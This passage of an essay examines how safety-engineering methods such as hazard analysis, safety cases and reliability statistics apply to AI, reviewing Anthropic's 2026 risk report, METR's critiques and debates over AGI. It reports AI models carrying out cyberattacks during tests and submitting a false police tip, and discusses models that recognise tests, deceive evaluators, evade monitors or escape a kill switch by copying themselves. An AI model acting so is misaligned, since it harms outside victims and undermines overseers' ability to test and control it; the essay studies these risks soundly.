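Many people in AI companies were still unconvinced by these methods. A product manager whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed described them as "so far from where our engineering culture is at", and thought that companies would need to hire a new type of person and change what they rewarded. A safety engineer who works on autonomous machines and has talked to AI organisations about the methods reports that people there seriously doubt they apply and prefer the usual techniques of computer science.

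Alignment researchers have a more specific reason to doubt STPA. It suits systems in which analysts can map how the parts direct one another, and nobody can draw that map for the inside of a neural network, so it offers little help with giving a network the right goals. Analysts instead treat the model as one part of a larger system and try to limit the damage from outside the model. That is useful for the hospital, but the limits may not hold a machine much cleverer than the people who set them.

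The published safety policies gave little sign that the companies had adopted anything similar. Mylius found that the policies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way to find hazards. He suggested that a company assign one or two people to try STPA on a single danger and record the cost. Rismani's participants had said they wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before adopting it. Only such a trial, run on a real system with the developer's own information, could provide much of that evidence, and Mylius, Doshi and Tetteh had all been unable to run one.

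## Safety cases and the dispute over general AI, 2024 to 2026

AI companies have been more willing to borrow another tool from the same engineers, the safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required one for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to explain in writing why its platform is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the explanation. This approach suits AI fairly well, because nobody has good detailed rules for it yet and developers know far more about their models than any official.

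The idea reached AI partly through governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks of their models. That November the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests such models, held a conference on the frameworks in Berkeley, California, and asked how developers could adapt best practices from other industries. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two engineers who had been among the first to propose structured safety cases, sent a paper in response. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* described how engineers make aircraft software safe and compared this with what AI developers were doing.

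Robin Bloomfield works at City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby at SRI's Computer Science Laboratory, where Peter Neumann, the moderator of the RISKS Forum, also worked. Both wrote about how to check AI software as early as 1988, when CPSR was near its peak. Rushby therefore personally connects the reliability critics' world with the people who now assess advanced AI.

Despite this link, the 43 references in Bloomfield and Rushby's paper include nothing by the critics Parnas, Smith, Borning or Neumann, though they do include Perrow's *Normal Accidents* and Scott Sagan's study of accidents with nuclear weapons. Since a colleague of Neumann's wrote about distrust of critical software without citing the critics, it is less surprising that machine learning researchers did the same. Perhaps engineers mostly cite methods they can use, and the critics had mainly offered reasons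 for distrust.

### How a safety case works

Suppose somebody had to write a safety case for the traffic light that caught Smith's tractor. The main claim is that the light never turns green while a vehicle from the other road is still crossing. The argument is that every vehicle has time to get clear. The evidence is that traffic moves fast enough to cross in 2.4 seconds and that the timer waited at least 3 seconds in each of 10,000 tests, so the claim seems to follow.

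Bloomfield and Rushby want the case's writers to include their doubts too, which they call defeaters, as claims that somebody has to answer. One defeater here is that some vehicles are slower. The tractor needs 6 seconds, so the writers might lengthen the wait to 7. That deals with the tractor, but not with a car that stalls halfway. A sensor that keeps both lights red until the junction is empty would deal with both, but then they would have to address what happens when the sensor fails.

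A team can finish a safety case only when it has refuted every defeater or openly accepted the remaining risk. It keeps the refuted defeaters on file so that a reviewer with the same worry can see the answer.

Bloomfield and Rushby want people to accept a conclusion only when they cannot think of any new information that would change their minds. Whether a conclusion meets this standard depends heavily on who is judging, since the designers of the radar at Thule might have said the same of their system before it mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. Bloomfield and Rushby recognize this problem, and consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in such work. They suggest that somebody also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

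Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what a test measures from what people want to know. The 10,000 tests measured the timer, but any conclusion about collisions also depends on the speed of traffic, which testing the timer can't reveal. AI developers rely heavily on random tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests give very low confidence, because nobody has a theory that connects a model's behaviour in them to its behaviour in use.

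### The aircraft method and general-purpose models

Before an autopilot flies, its engineers describe the aircraft and the weather it will meet. They state what the autopilot should do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. Then they specify how the software will work and verify that it works that way. The eighth and last step is the safety case, which has to show that the other seven were enough.

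Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a verification failure, although the industry relies mainly on code reviews and tests and uses very little mathematical proof. They trace the accidents to safety requirements that didn't cover a hazard. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and nobody had properly dealt with this hazard before two aircraft crashed.

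A general-purpose model makes nearly every step difficult. The first five are difficult because its developer doesn't know where customers will use it, and the next two because nobody understands in detail how it works. The last step, the safety case, is supposed to be an argument about the other seven, so it depends on them.

Bloomfield and Rushby found little sign in company and government frameworks that anyone had faced this problem. Developers tested their models weakly and then adjusted the same models to fix what they found, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They thought better of a proposal called guaranteed safe AI, which would combine a safety specification, a model of the world and a program that verifies one against the other. But they thought it covered only three of the eight steps and left out hazard analysis and the check on requirements,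 the steps where aircraft builders make mistakes.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommended guarding the AI with a simpler, better understood program, like the one that checked the hospital's bookings. This works when it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. For example, the operators of a nuclear reactor can tell whether it is safe from a few measurements of flow, temperature and pressure, without knowing everything that goes on in the core. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggested backing up one AI with a different one, but warned that, as Knight and Leveson had shown, nobody can assume the two will fail independently.

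They did not think developers could get there by trying harder at what they already did. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous running, and engineers need different methods from their everyday ones to meet it. They wanted developers to start by taking a few typical uses of a model through all eight steps.

### "Safe use of AI"

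A year later, the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) made the point much more strongly in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They urged people to stop trying to make AI models safe in themselves and instead build systems that use AI safely.

Bloomfield and Rushby rank systems by how much of the work AI does. In a self-driving car, conventional engineering surrounds the AI and can check it. In a logistics system, AI does more, but the system has one purpose, so engineers can list the harms it might do. Some newer products are little more than a wrapper around a language model. General agents, which might do almost any job a person does at a computer, are at the far end of the ranking. As AI does more of the work, developers rely more on training the model to behave, and Bloomfield and Rushby think this usually gives little credible assurance. They call the alignment of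 opaque models "an intractable problem".

Bloomfield and Rushby's advice is very good for the car but weaker for more general systems. By their own account, it is hard to say what counts as correct work by a general agent, and the program that checks it will probably have to be another AI. If an opaque model can't be trusted, relying on an opaque checker needs some justification. They require the checker to be demonstrably more reliable than the model it watches, but they don't describe how to show this. For general agents, safe use therefore moves some of the alignment problem to the checker rather than avoiding it, which is still useful if the checker's task is easier.

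Bloomfield and Rushby also thought AGI was remote, and called the attention to existential risk a distraction that amounted to regulatory capture. This view has held up poorly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic's researchers were using an unreleased model to write software and generate training data for AI. METR, which evaluates models independently of their developers, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

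One episode from that summer shows why it is hard to choose between safe AI and safe use. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks on outside organisations during tests meant to be internal. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's list of the company's failings, including a letter to Congress that said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

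The test was misconfigured, and a safety engineer would want to know how it came to be connected to other people's computers. Proper isolation would have kept the models from reaching real victims, but it would not have changed their readiness to attack. If Anthropic had repaired only the test or only the model, the other fault would have remained.

### One claim taken apart

Anthropic has also published something close to a real safety case. The first step was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Four people wrote the report, including Holden Karnofsky, who had called the 2013 meeting with MIRI.

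The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. By then the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE, the company attributed the change to the recent security incidents.

For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it would have to be inclined to do something terrible, be able to do it, and get past the people and programs that guard against it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the rating with eight claims, which fit this scheme roughly as follows:

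| Support | What Anthropic claims | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The models are not able to | They are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which would let them do harm unnoticed | Their abilities may be stronger than tests suggest, or may grow suddenly in a larger model |
| The models are not inclined to | The misalignment people know about would do little harm, and severe misalignment throughout a model that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | The models may recognise tests and behave well only in them |
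| Partial misalignment would do little harm | This covers severe misalignment that nobody knows of and that appears only in some situations | Those situations may be harder to find, and worse, than testers expect |
| Safeguards would stop a catastrophe | This is likely for known or situational misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" if a model is misaligned throughout and nobody knows | The monitoring may be weaker than the company thinks |
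| Nothing important is missing | The company has considered the threats well enough, and the risk that somebody makes a model misaligned on purpose is low | There may be a route to disaster that nobody has thought of |

Anthropic itself lists the first three doubts under limitations. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, these are defeaters that Anthropic has accepted as remaining risk instead of refuting.

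Anthropic bases its claim that severe, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and tests of the finished models. It judges that two of these supports make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it only "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make it "very unlikely".

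People can combine evidence like this if the different kinds do not all fail together. Suppose one model in ten is severely misaligned, and two checks each miss a fifth of the misaligned models and never raise a false alarm. If their misses are independent, a model that passes both has about a 0.4 per cent chance of being misaligned. If both checks miss the same models, the chance is about 2.2 per cent, the same as after one check. A misaligned model that can detect when people are testing it could pass many checks at once. METR (2026) had already raised this possibility in March, in a review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

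Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe (the first row of the table). They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

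An argument based on what a machine can't do can be very strong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't hold enough fissile material. This is much better than a calculation that an explosion is improbable. But a reactor's designers choose that limit and it stays fixed, whereas Anthropic is trying to make each model more capable than the last. Each gain in capability weakens the argument that mattered most to its reviewers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities, and Anthropic's models improved a great deal in the following year.

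Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto their review. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but an aircraft manufacturer has no such power over its regulator. There is also no agreed way to check a case of this kind. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complained in September that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but it is hard to see what observation would prove that something was "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely".

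### Achiam's charge and Byrnes's reply

Some people in AI had wanted a much stronger turn towards engineering, and much earlier. In 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on Twitter that the "wholesale rejection" of other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" ever made by a group of otherwise very smart people. He meant people worried about extinction from AI, among whom he counted himself. In 2022 he added that the field should write a specification for AGI, which he pictured as hundreds of pages setting out the right behaviour and the acceptable error rate for each area of use.

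"Rejection" is a strong word, since most AI safety researchers never considered the engineers' practices closely enough to reject them. Steven Byrnes eventually gave Achiam a considered rejection of sorts in his post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, which defends the supposed mistake.

Byrnes had an unusual background for an alignment researcher. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and part of the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He saw how this work was done but did not do it himself. The engineers knew exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions, and they understood it well enough to predict its measurements. They tested it mostly to find out where those predictions were wrong. Odd readings in a vibration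 test could worry them even if the device survived. The part for the solar probe worked the first time it went near the sun, where nobody could have tested it beforehand. But it had one narrow job and, unlike SDI, did not have to work against an enemy.

Byrnes then asked what the equivalent would be for an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one. An AGI would be so valuable because it could come up with such things, and for the same reason nobody could write down beforehand what it should do on a given day. It would also make too many decisions, too fast, for people to keep track of.

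In the second half of the post, however, Byrnes regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum, because the first AGIs that spread around the world and get a chance to entrench their power will have to make good decisions without a rehearsal, much like the solar probe. He considers the task "hopeless" without these practices and merely "very difficult" with them. He supposes that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motives instead of its actions, and says he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification. He also thinks AI companies lack the ability, culture and time for this sort of engineering, and mostly don't want to do it.

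Byrnes and Achiam both want rigour but disagree about whether a long document would provide it. Byrnes considers a document that only lists what an AGI must not do, such as break the law. He argues that an AGI which follows the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AGI follows the spirit, he thinks 300 pages are no better than a single line telling it not to do bad things. His point about loopholes is strong, but the second is too hasty, because people of goodwill disagree about what is bad. That is one reason countries have thick books of statutes, and a well-meaning AGI might need a long list too.

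### Objections from other engineers

Several of Byrnes's readers who had built spacecraft systems or large computer networks pressed him on what a specification is for. One pointed out that AI companies already spend much of their safety effort on a huge document about how their chatbots should behave, for example when somebody asks for a bioweapon or medical advice. The document gets longer as the models improve. To that extent, the companies are doing what Achiam wanted. But an aircraft engineer can also show that software meets its specification, and nobody can do this for a language model.

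Another reader brought up Leveson's methods, including STPA, which need only a list of unacceptable outcomes and the states that lead to them. Such a list is enough for the hospital's coding agent, but it helps less with an AGI if nobody can foresee such a state or respond to it in time.

A third objection was that engineers could make AI 99.99 per cent reliable at narrow tasks, and that this would be a large part of the solution. Byrnes compared this to a plan for a car that works on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour. The plan is better than nothing, but people are going to drive the car fast in cold rain. He thinks language models can be very reliable in familiar situations but are not robust in strange ones. After years of work, nobody had built one that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules.

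He also doesn't expect the gradual improvement of AI to offer much reassurance. If you were afraid that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, you wouldn't learn whether it was safe by first exploding one a tenth of the size. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2013 about an AI whose growing abilities change its situation. The comparison fits a danger that appears all at once, but other dangers give some warning, as when Anthropic's models attacked three organisations without causing a catastrophe.

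One commenter was hopeful because people will be dealing with a data centre full of AIs rather than a single all-powerful one, and engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. If one copy in a thousand went wrong, the commenter reasoned, the others could catch it. But the copies come from the same training, so they are even more likely to fail together than the programs that Knight and Leveson's students wrote separately.

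Someone else proposed a switch, disconnected from any network, that cuts power to the data centre. It is simple enough for ordinary reliability engineering, and people can build it without predicting what the AGI will do. It would be well worth having, but it has to stay within reach of people who are willing to use it, and a capable AGI might talk them out of it. The switch also won't help once the AGI has copied itself elsewhere.

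The most discouraging comment came from an engineer with long experience of big cloud systems, who wrote that once a system works 99.9 per cent of the time, each further improvement costs far more than the last. The builders also have to give up features they can't check and make changes more slowly, so a company serious about safety would lose to its competitors. Byrnes had similarly complained that the companies lacked time. This competitive pressure is an argument for regulation, which is how aviation came to accept such burdens.

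### A refinery engineer's verdict

In December 2025 MIRI published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by someone from the engineers' side who had assessed risks at the oil company ExxonMobil before joining the AI debate.

Its most useful idea is the difference between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices when a tyre goes flat on the road, but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. Developers test models for deception by giving them a chance to deceive and watching whether they take it. Training a model until it always passes could teach it to recognise the test or to lie better, rather than to stop deceiving, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. That possibility would be a good defeater for any safety case that relies on clean test results.

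The engineer also compared the risks that people accept. A well-run refinery routinely tolerates about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from any one source. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than 3 in a million. For human extinction from AI, the engineer used the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question's wording.

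MIRI's engineer guessed that an international ban on superintelligence would make extinction 10 to 100 times less likely, and that a huge investment in alignment would make it another 10 times less likely. If the most optimistic guesses are right, the two measures together would cut a 5 per cent risk of extinction to 5 in 100,000, which is still about 17 times Compton's limit.

The engineer admits that there is no historical data, and a survey of opinions is a poor substitute for a failure rate. But even if the experts' estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk before any precautions would still be more than 150 times Compton's limit.

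The engineer writing for MIRI thought that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of machines smarter than people, because it relies on years of records and a detailed understanding of causes. But the engineer did not conclude that AI developers could ignore risk assessment. A mature industry doesn't begin an operation unless it can guarantee safety to the required level. Parnas had applied much the same standard to SDI.

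### Present machines and future ones

Much of this dispute is between people who have different systems in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby were writing about AI only a little more powerful than that of 2025, while Byrnes was writing about an AGI that he doesn't expect to be a language model. His argument doesn't rule out putting a guard around a hospital's coding agent. The two sides disagree little in principle about present systems, and cost, habit and competition explain more of the neglect of hazard analysis than this dispute does.

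Bloomfield and Rushby, Byrnes, and MIRI's engineer all doubt that anyone can currently guarantee how a powerful, opaque model will behave, but they draw different conclusions about AGI. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that people should give up on aligning such models, Byrnes that people need to find a way to do it, and MIRI's engineer that nobody should build a superintelligent one until someone has found one. Bloomfield and Rushby were willing to give up on alignment because they expected AGI to stay remote. If AGI is close and alignment is as intractable as they say, guards are not enough, and their position leads to that of MIRI's engineer.

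Arguments from both sides of the dispute apply to the models that Anthropic used internally in 2026. The company monitored them and could switch them off, so Bloomfield and Rushby's advice applied directly. But the models were also helping to produce their successors. A guard that blocks a dangerous command today may not detect a subtle fault in the training data for next year's model, and by then reviewers may no longer be able to say that the model lacks the capability to do great harm.

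## What AI safety missed by working apart

Once a company can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do great harm, it needs other evidence of safety, and much of that evidence comes from tests. By 1993, engineers had worked out how little even a perfect test record can show about the risk of rare disasters. Papers on language models were citing this work by 2025, more than thirty years later.

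### What a perfect test record can show

Suppose a program fails once in every 1,000 uses. Its chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, you can be 95 per cent confident that the program fails less often than once in 1,000 uses.

The same reasoning works for any number of tests. If the failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

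For a machine that runs continuously, you can count hours instead of tests. To demonstrate that software meets civil aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, you would have to run it for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without such a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this target leaves about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

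None of the obvious ways to shorten the wait helps enough, including running many copies at once. In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running day and night, you would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

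Fixing each fault as you find it helps less and less, because the common faults turn up first and the rest are rare. Littlewood and Strigini report that one command and control system ran 3.7 times as long between failures after total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another option is to have three programs vote. Knight and Leveson had already shown that separately written programs tend to fail together, and Butler and Finelli explained why nobody could prove that a particular set was an exception. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. You could test them for a century, probably see no joint failure,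 and conclude that they were independent, which would lead you to overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what somebody with no previous opinion of a program should believe after watching it run perfectly. On their assumptions, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. Anyone much more confident than this must be relying on other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design or long experience with very similar programs.

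These papers quantify part of Parnas's argument that nobody could have good reason to trust the SDI software. They share its limitation, because software that nobody can prove reliable may still be reliable. Butler and Finelli predicted that disasters were almost certain to become more frequent without a major change in methods. This hasn't happened in aviation, at least not for the reason they gave, since Bloomfield and Rushby trace modern accidents to gaps in the requirements.

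Engineers also disagreed about how to handle the limit on what statistical testing can show. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for industrial electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

### A million tasks a day

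The arithmetic matters more for AI agents because people use them so much. A coding agent might do a million tasks a day for its developer's customers and could delete something irreplaceable on any of them. The developer might test the agent and see no such deletion.

| Test tasks without a disaster | Failure rate the developer can rule out | Disasters a day that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | More than 1 in 100 | Up to 10,000 |
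| 3,000 | More than 1 in 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| 3 million | More than 1 in a million | Up to 1 |

The developer would need to run the agent on about 1.1 billion tasks without a disaster to show that there will be fewer than one a year. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, it can run thousands of copies at once fairly cheaply. But it also needs a billion varied tasks like the ones its customers will set, and a way to tell whether each one went wrong.

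All of this assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. The tests of the hospital's agent included no patient with two treatments in one day, so even a billion passed tests would have given no upper bound on how often it deleted such a patient's chemotherapy. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test cases must be statistically representative of real inputs, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one setting from its performance in another.

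*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the rule of three to eight sets of test prompts used to support claims about AI safety. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59 per cent chance of a perfect score on it. Test writers also tend to produce many prompts from the same template, so the 520 prompts may be only as informative as about 150 independent ones.

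A model that can recognise a test creates a worse problem, because a thousand good results may all depend on a single decision about how to behave in tests. Programs of the 1980s couldn't recognise a test, so the older work needed extending to cover models that can.

Kaur nevertheless defends testing. For harms that occur about once in 100 prompts, 299 clean results are enough, and seven of the eight test sets are that large. For rarer harms, expert attacks offer a partial way around the limit. Suppose a team of experts attacking a model for a week would succeed nine times in ten if it were unsafe and one time in ten if it were acceptably safe. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. In one of Kaur's examples, where the harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

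This is an improvement on random testing, because the team searches for failures instead of waiting for them. But someone has to measure how often the team succeeds, by having it attack a model known to be dangerous. Kaur found that almost no laboratories report this success rate. The estimate would also be too high if the new model were better than the dangerous one at recognising tests.

Some recent papers draw on the engineering literature. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites their later work, and its title closely matches their observation that a program's reliability varies considerably between users. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task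 in several steps, cites bounds that engineers derived from failure-free software tests. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents' reliability, uses the rule of three to set its number of runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites standards from nuclear power, cars and industrial control.

Companies' published results have improved less. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result for a yes-or-no measure of harm that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents described how far the trials depended on one another. Anthropic's document on Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But testers had collected five responses to each prompt, and the document didn't give the number of bad responses, so readers couldn't calculate how often a user would get one.

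The delay mattered, though less than the thirty-year gap suggests. Yudkowsky worked through the statistics of a thousand trials without a failure in 2013, and Russell and colleagues knew in 2015 that guarantees from sampling needed impractical amounts of data. AI safety researchers therefore already had the idea, but it didn't change how results were reported. Earlier attention to the engineers would probably have led companies to publish limits with their clean results and spend less effort on larger benchmarks for rare catastrophes. It would not have given them a way to measure those catastrophes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a method for deciding when to stop testing, and lists as a limitation that the method can't deal with an unobserved failure that is improbable but very harmful.

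### A false tip in Philadelphia

If testing can't reveal every rare failure, people will discover some in use. Engineers in several industries have learned to treat such discoveries as valuable and to share them quickly. AECL failed to do this when it told a hospital that it knew of no other Therac-25 overdoses.

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that one of the pages belonged to a police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form and indicated it might have information about a killing.

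Anthropic told the Philadelphia police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026). The tip probably did little harm because it had gone to spam, but the police still called the delay unacceptable. The headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

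A hazard analysis could have dealt with this in advance. Analysts could have written down the hazard that a model sends invented information to somebody who may act on it, and blocked the model from submitting any form on a live site, without having to foresee a murder investigation. The feedback was also poor, because the police could see only what looked like spam. Unless somebody at Anthropic was checking what the model submitted, the problem would probably go unnoticed.

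Anthropic later identified the date, the model and the task, so it must have had records. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between having information and being able to trace a failure with it. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and investigators know when to read them and what to look for. A log that nobody reads for weeks may help explain an incident but won't limit the damage.

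Aviation and medicine also have schemes that protect people who report their own mistakes. NASA has run a reporting system for American pilots since 1976, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Computer scientists had the RISKS Forum from 1985, though it offered no such protection. In 2020, Sean McGregor described a comparable public collection for AI, the AI Incident Database. It relies heavily on news stories, so it can't help much with a failure that only the developer knows about.

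This gap has done more practical damage than the one in statistics, because developers run similar tests on similar agents and could learn from one another's accidents within days. But a reporting scheme would have revealed the July tip sooner only if somebody at Anthropic had noticed it, so Anthropic had to fix its own monitoring first.

### Is AI too new for the old lessons?

"Unsafe at Any AUC", by Kroll and colleagues, argues that AI developers are repeating mistakes documented in other industries. Its title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car manufacturers, and AUC is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy. The paper draws six "unlearned lessons" from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger: organisations misjudge their risks, reward growth more than caution, rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe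 whole, and leave operators to take the blame.

One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. Interest rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the change. An AI company that got an alarming result from a safety test could do the same by deciding that the test was unrealistic. The temptation is hard to resist because that judgment would sometimes be correct.

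Kroll and colleagues' best remedy is for managers to decide beforehand how they will respond to a bad result. Their example is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large websites running. A team might promise that its service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, it stops launching new features until the service recovers. Managers can usually overrule this, but the rules make it awkward and difficult to do so. The method suits websites because small failures happen often enough to show everyone how reliable the service is. A company can't accept a few catastrophes a month, but it could still agree before a test which results would prevent a release.

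They also charge that people in AI safety often treat AI as "completely novel or alien" and think they must reinvent safety from scratch. Their examples are Yudkowsky's 2008 paper, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues.

The last of these charges is the easiest to check, and it is about half right. Hendrycks and colleagues write that people should expect methods for software safety "not to generalize" to machine learning. But they also warn against putting off safety engineering, citing a report for the US Defense Department which found that about 75 per cent of the decisions most important to a system's safety come early in its development. They discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, Three Mile Island and Challenger, and suggest that organisations modelled on aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants might one day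 run AI systems. These passages show that they did not want to start from scratch.

They point out that methods for electrical and mechanical equipment did not carry over to software, so methods for software may not carry over to trained networks. Parnas had already built his case against SDI on the first half of that argument. A claim that something is new can be sound engineering, but it has to be judged method by method.

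Yudkowsky's 2008 paper better fits the charge that AI safety researchers believed engineering had nothing to offer, since it cites no safety engineers. But that omission is weak evidence of what he believed, and in 2013 he discussed comparisons with space shuttle software and thought they could be useful. The field's early neglect of engineering is well documented, but Kroll and colleagues are less convincing when they attribute it to this belief.

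Kroll and colleagues' claims about organisations are sound, since nothing about neural networks makes managers more willing to hear bad news. But they are wrong to reject questions about risk "from AI" and to treat the worry about extinction as a distraction. Their approach depends on the assumption that the people in a system are generally trying in good faith to avoid accidents, which is why they want investigators not to blame them. That assumption is sensible for pilots and nurses but may be false of an AI agent, which might be looking for a way around the controls. The older studies of accidents offer little guidance on such a component.

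They cite 2023 work by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who led the hazard analysis of Codex, to support treating alignment as a description of what a system should do and not as a safety measure. This view is mostly right for the hospital's agent, which a separate program can check, but much less helpful for a model capable enough to defeat the check.

### Resigning and being independent

Parnas gave up a panel seat that paid $1,000 a day. He complained that advice on SDI was hard to trust because many of the advisers stood to gain from its funding. His university post made leaving easier for him than for most. Others took larger risks. Some activists with defence contracts could have lost their security clearances, and a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth. Finn and DuPont describe computer scientists who went to Xerox's research centre partly because they could work there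 without pressure to seek military funding. In Boston, a group called High Technology Professionals for Peace helped people find jobs outside the defence industry.

Forty years later, people began to leave AI companies for related reasons. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading companies in a published post.

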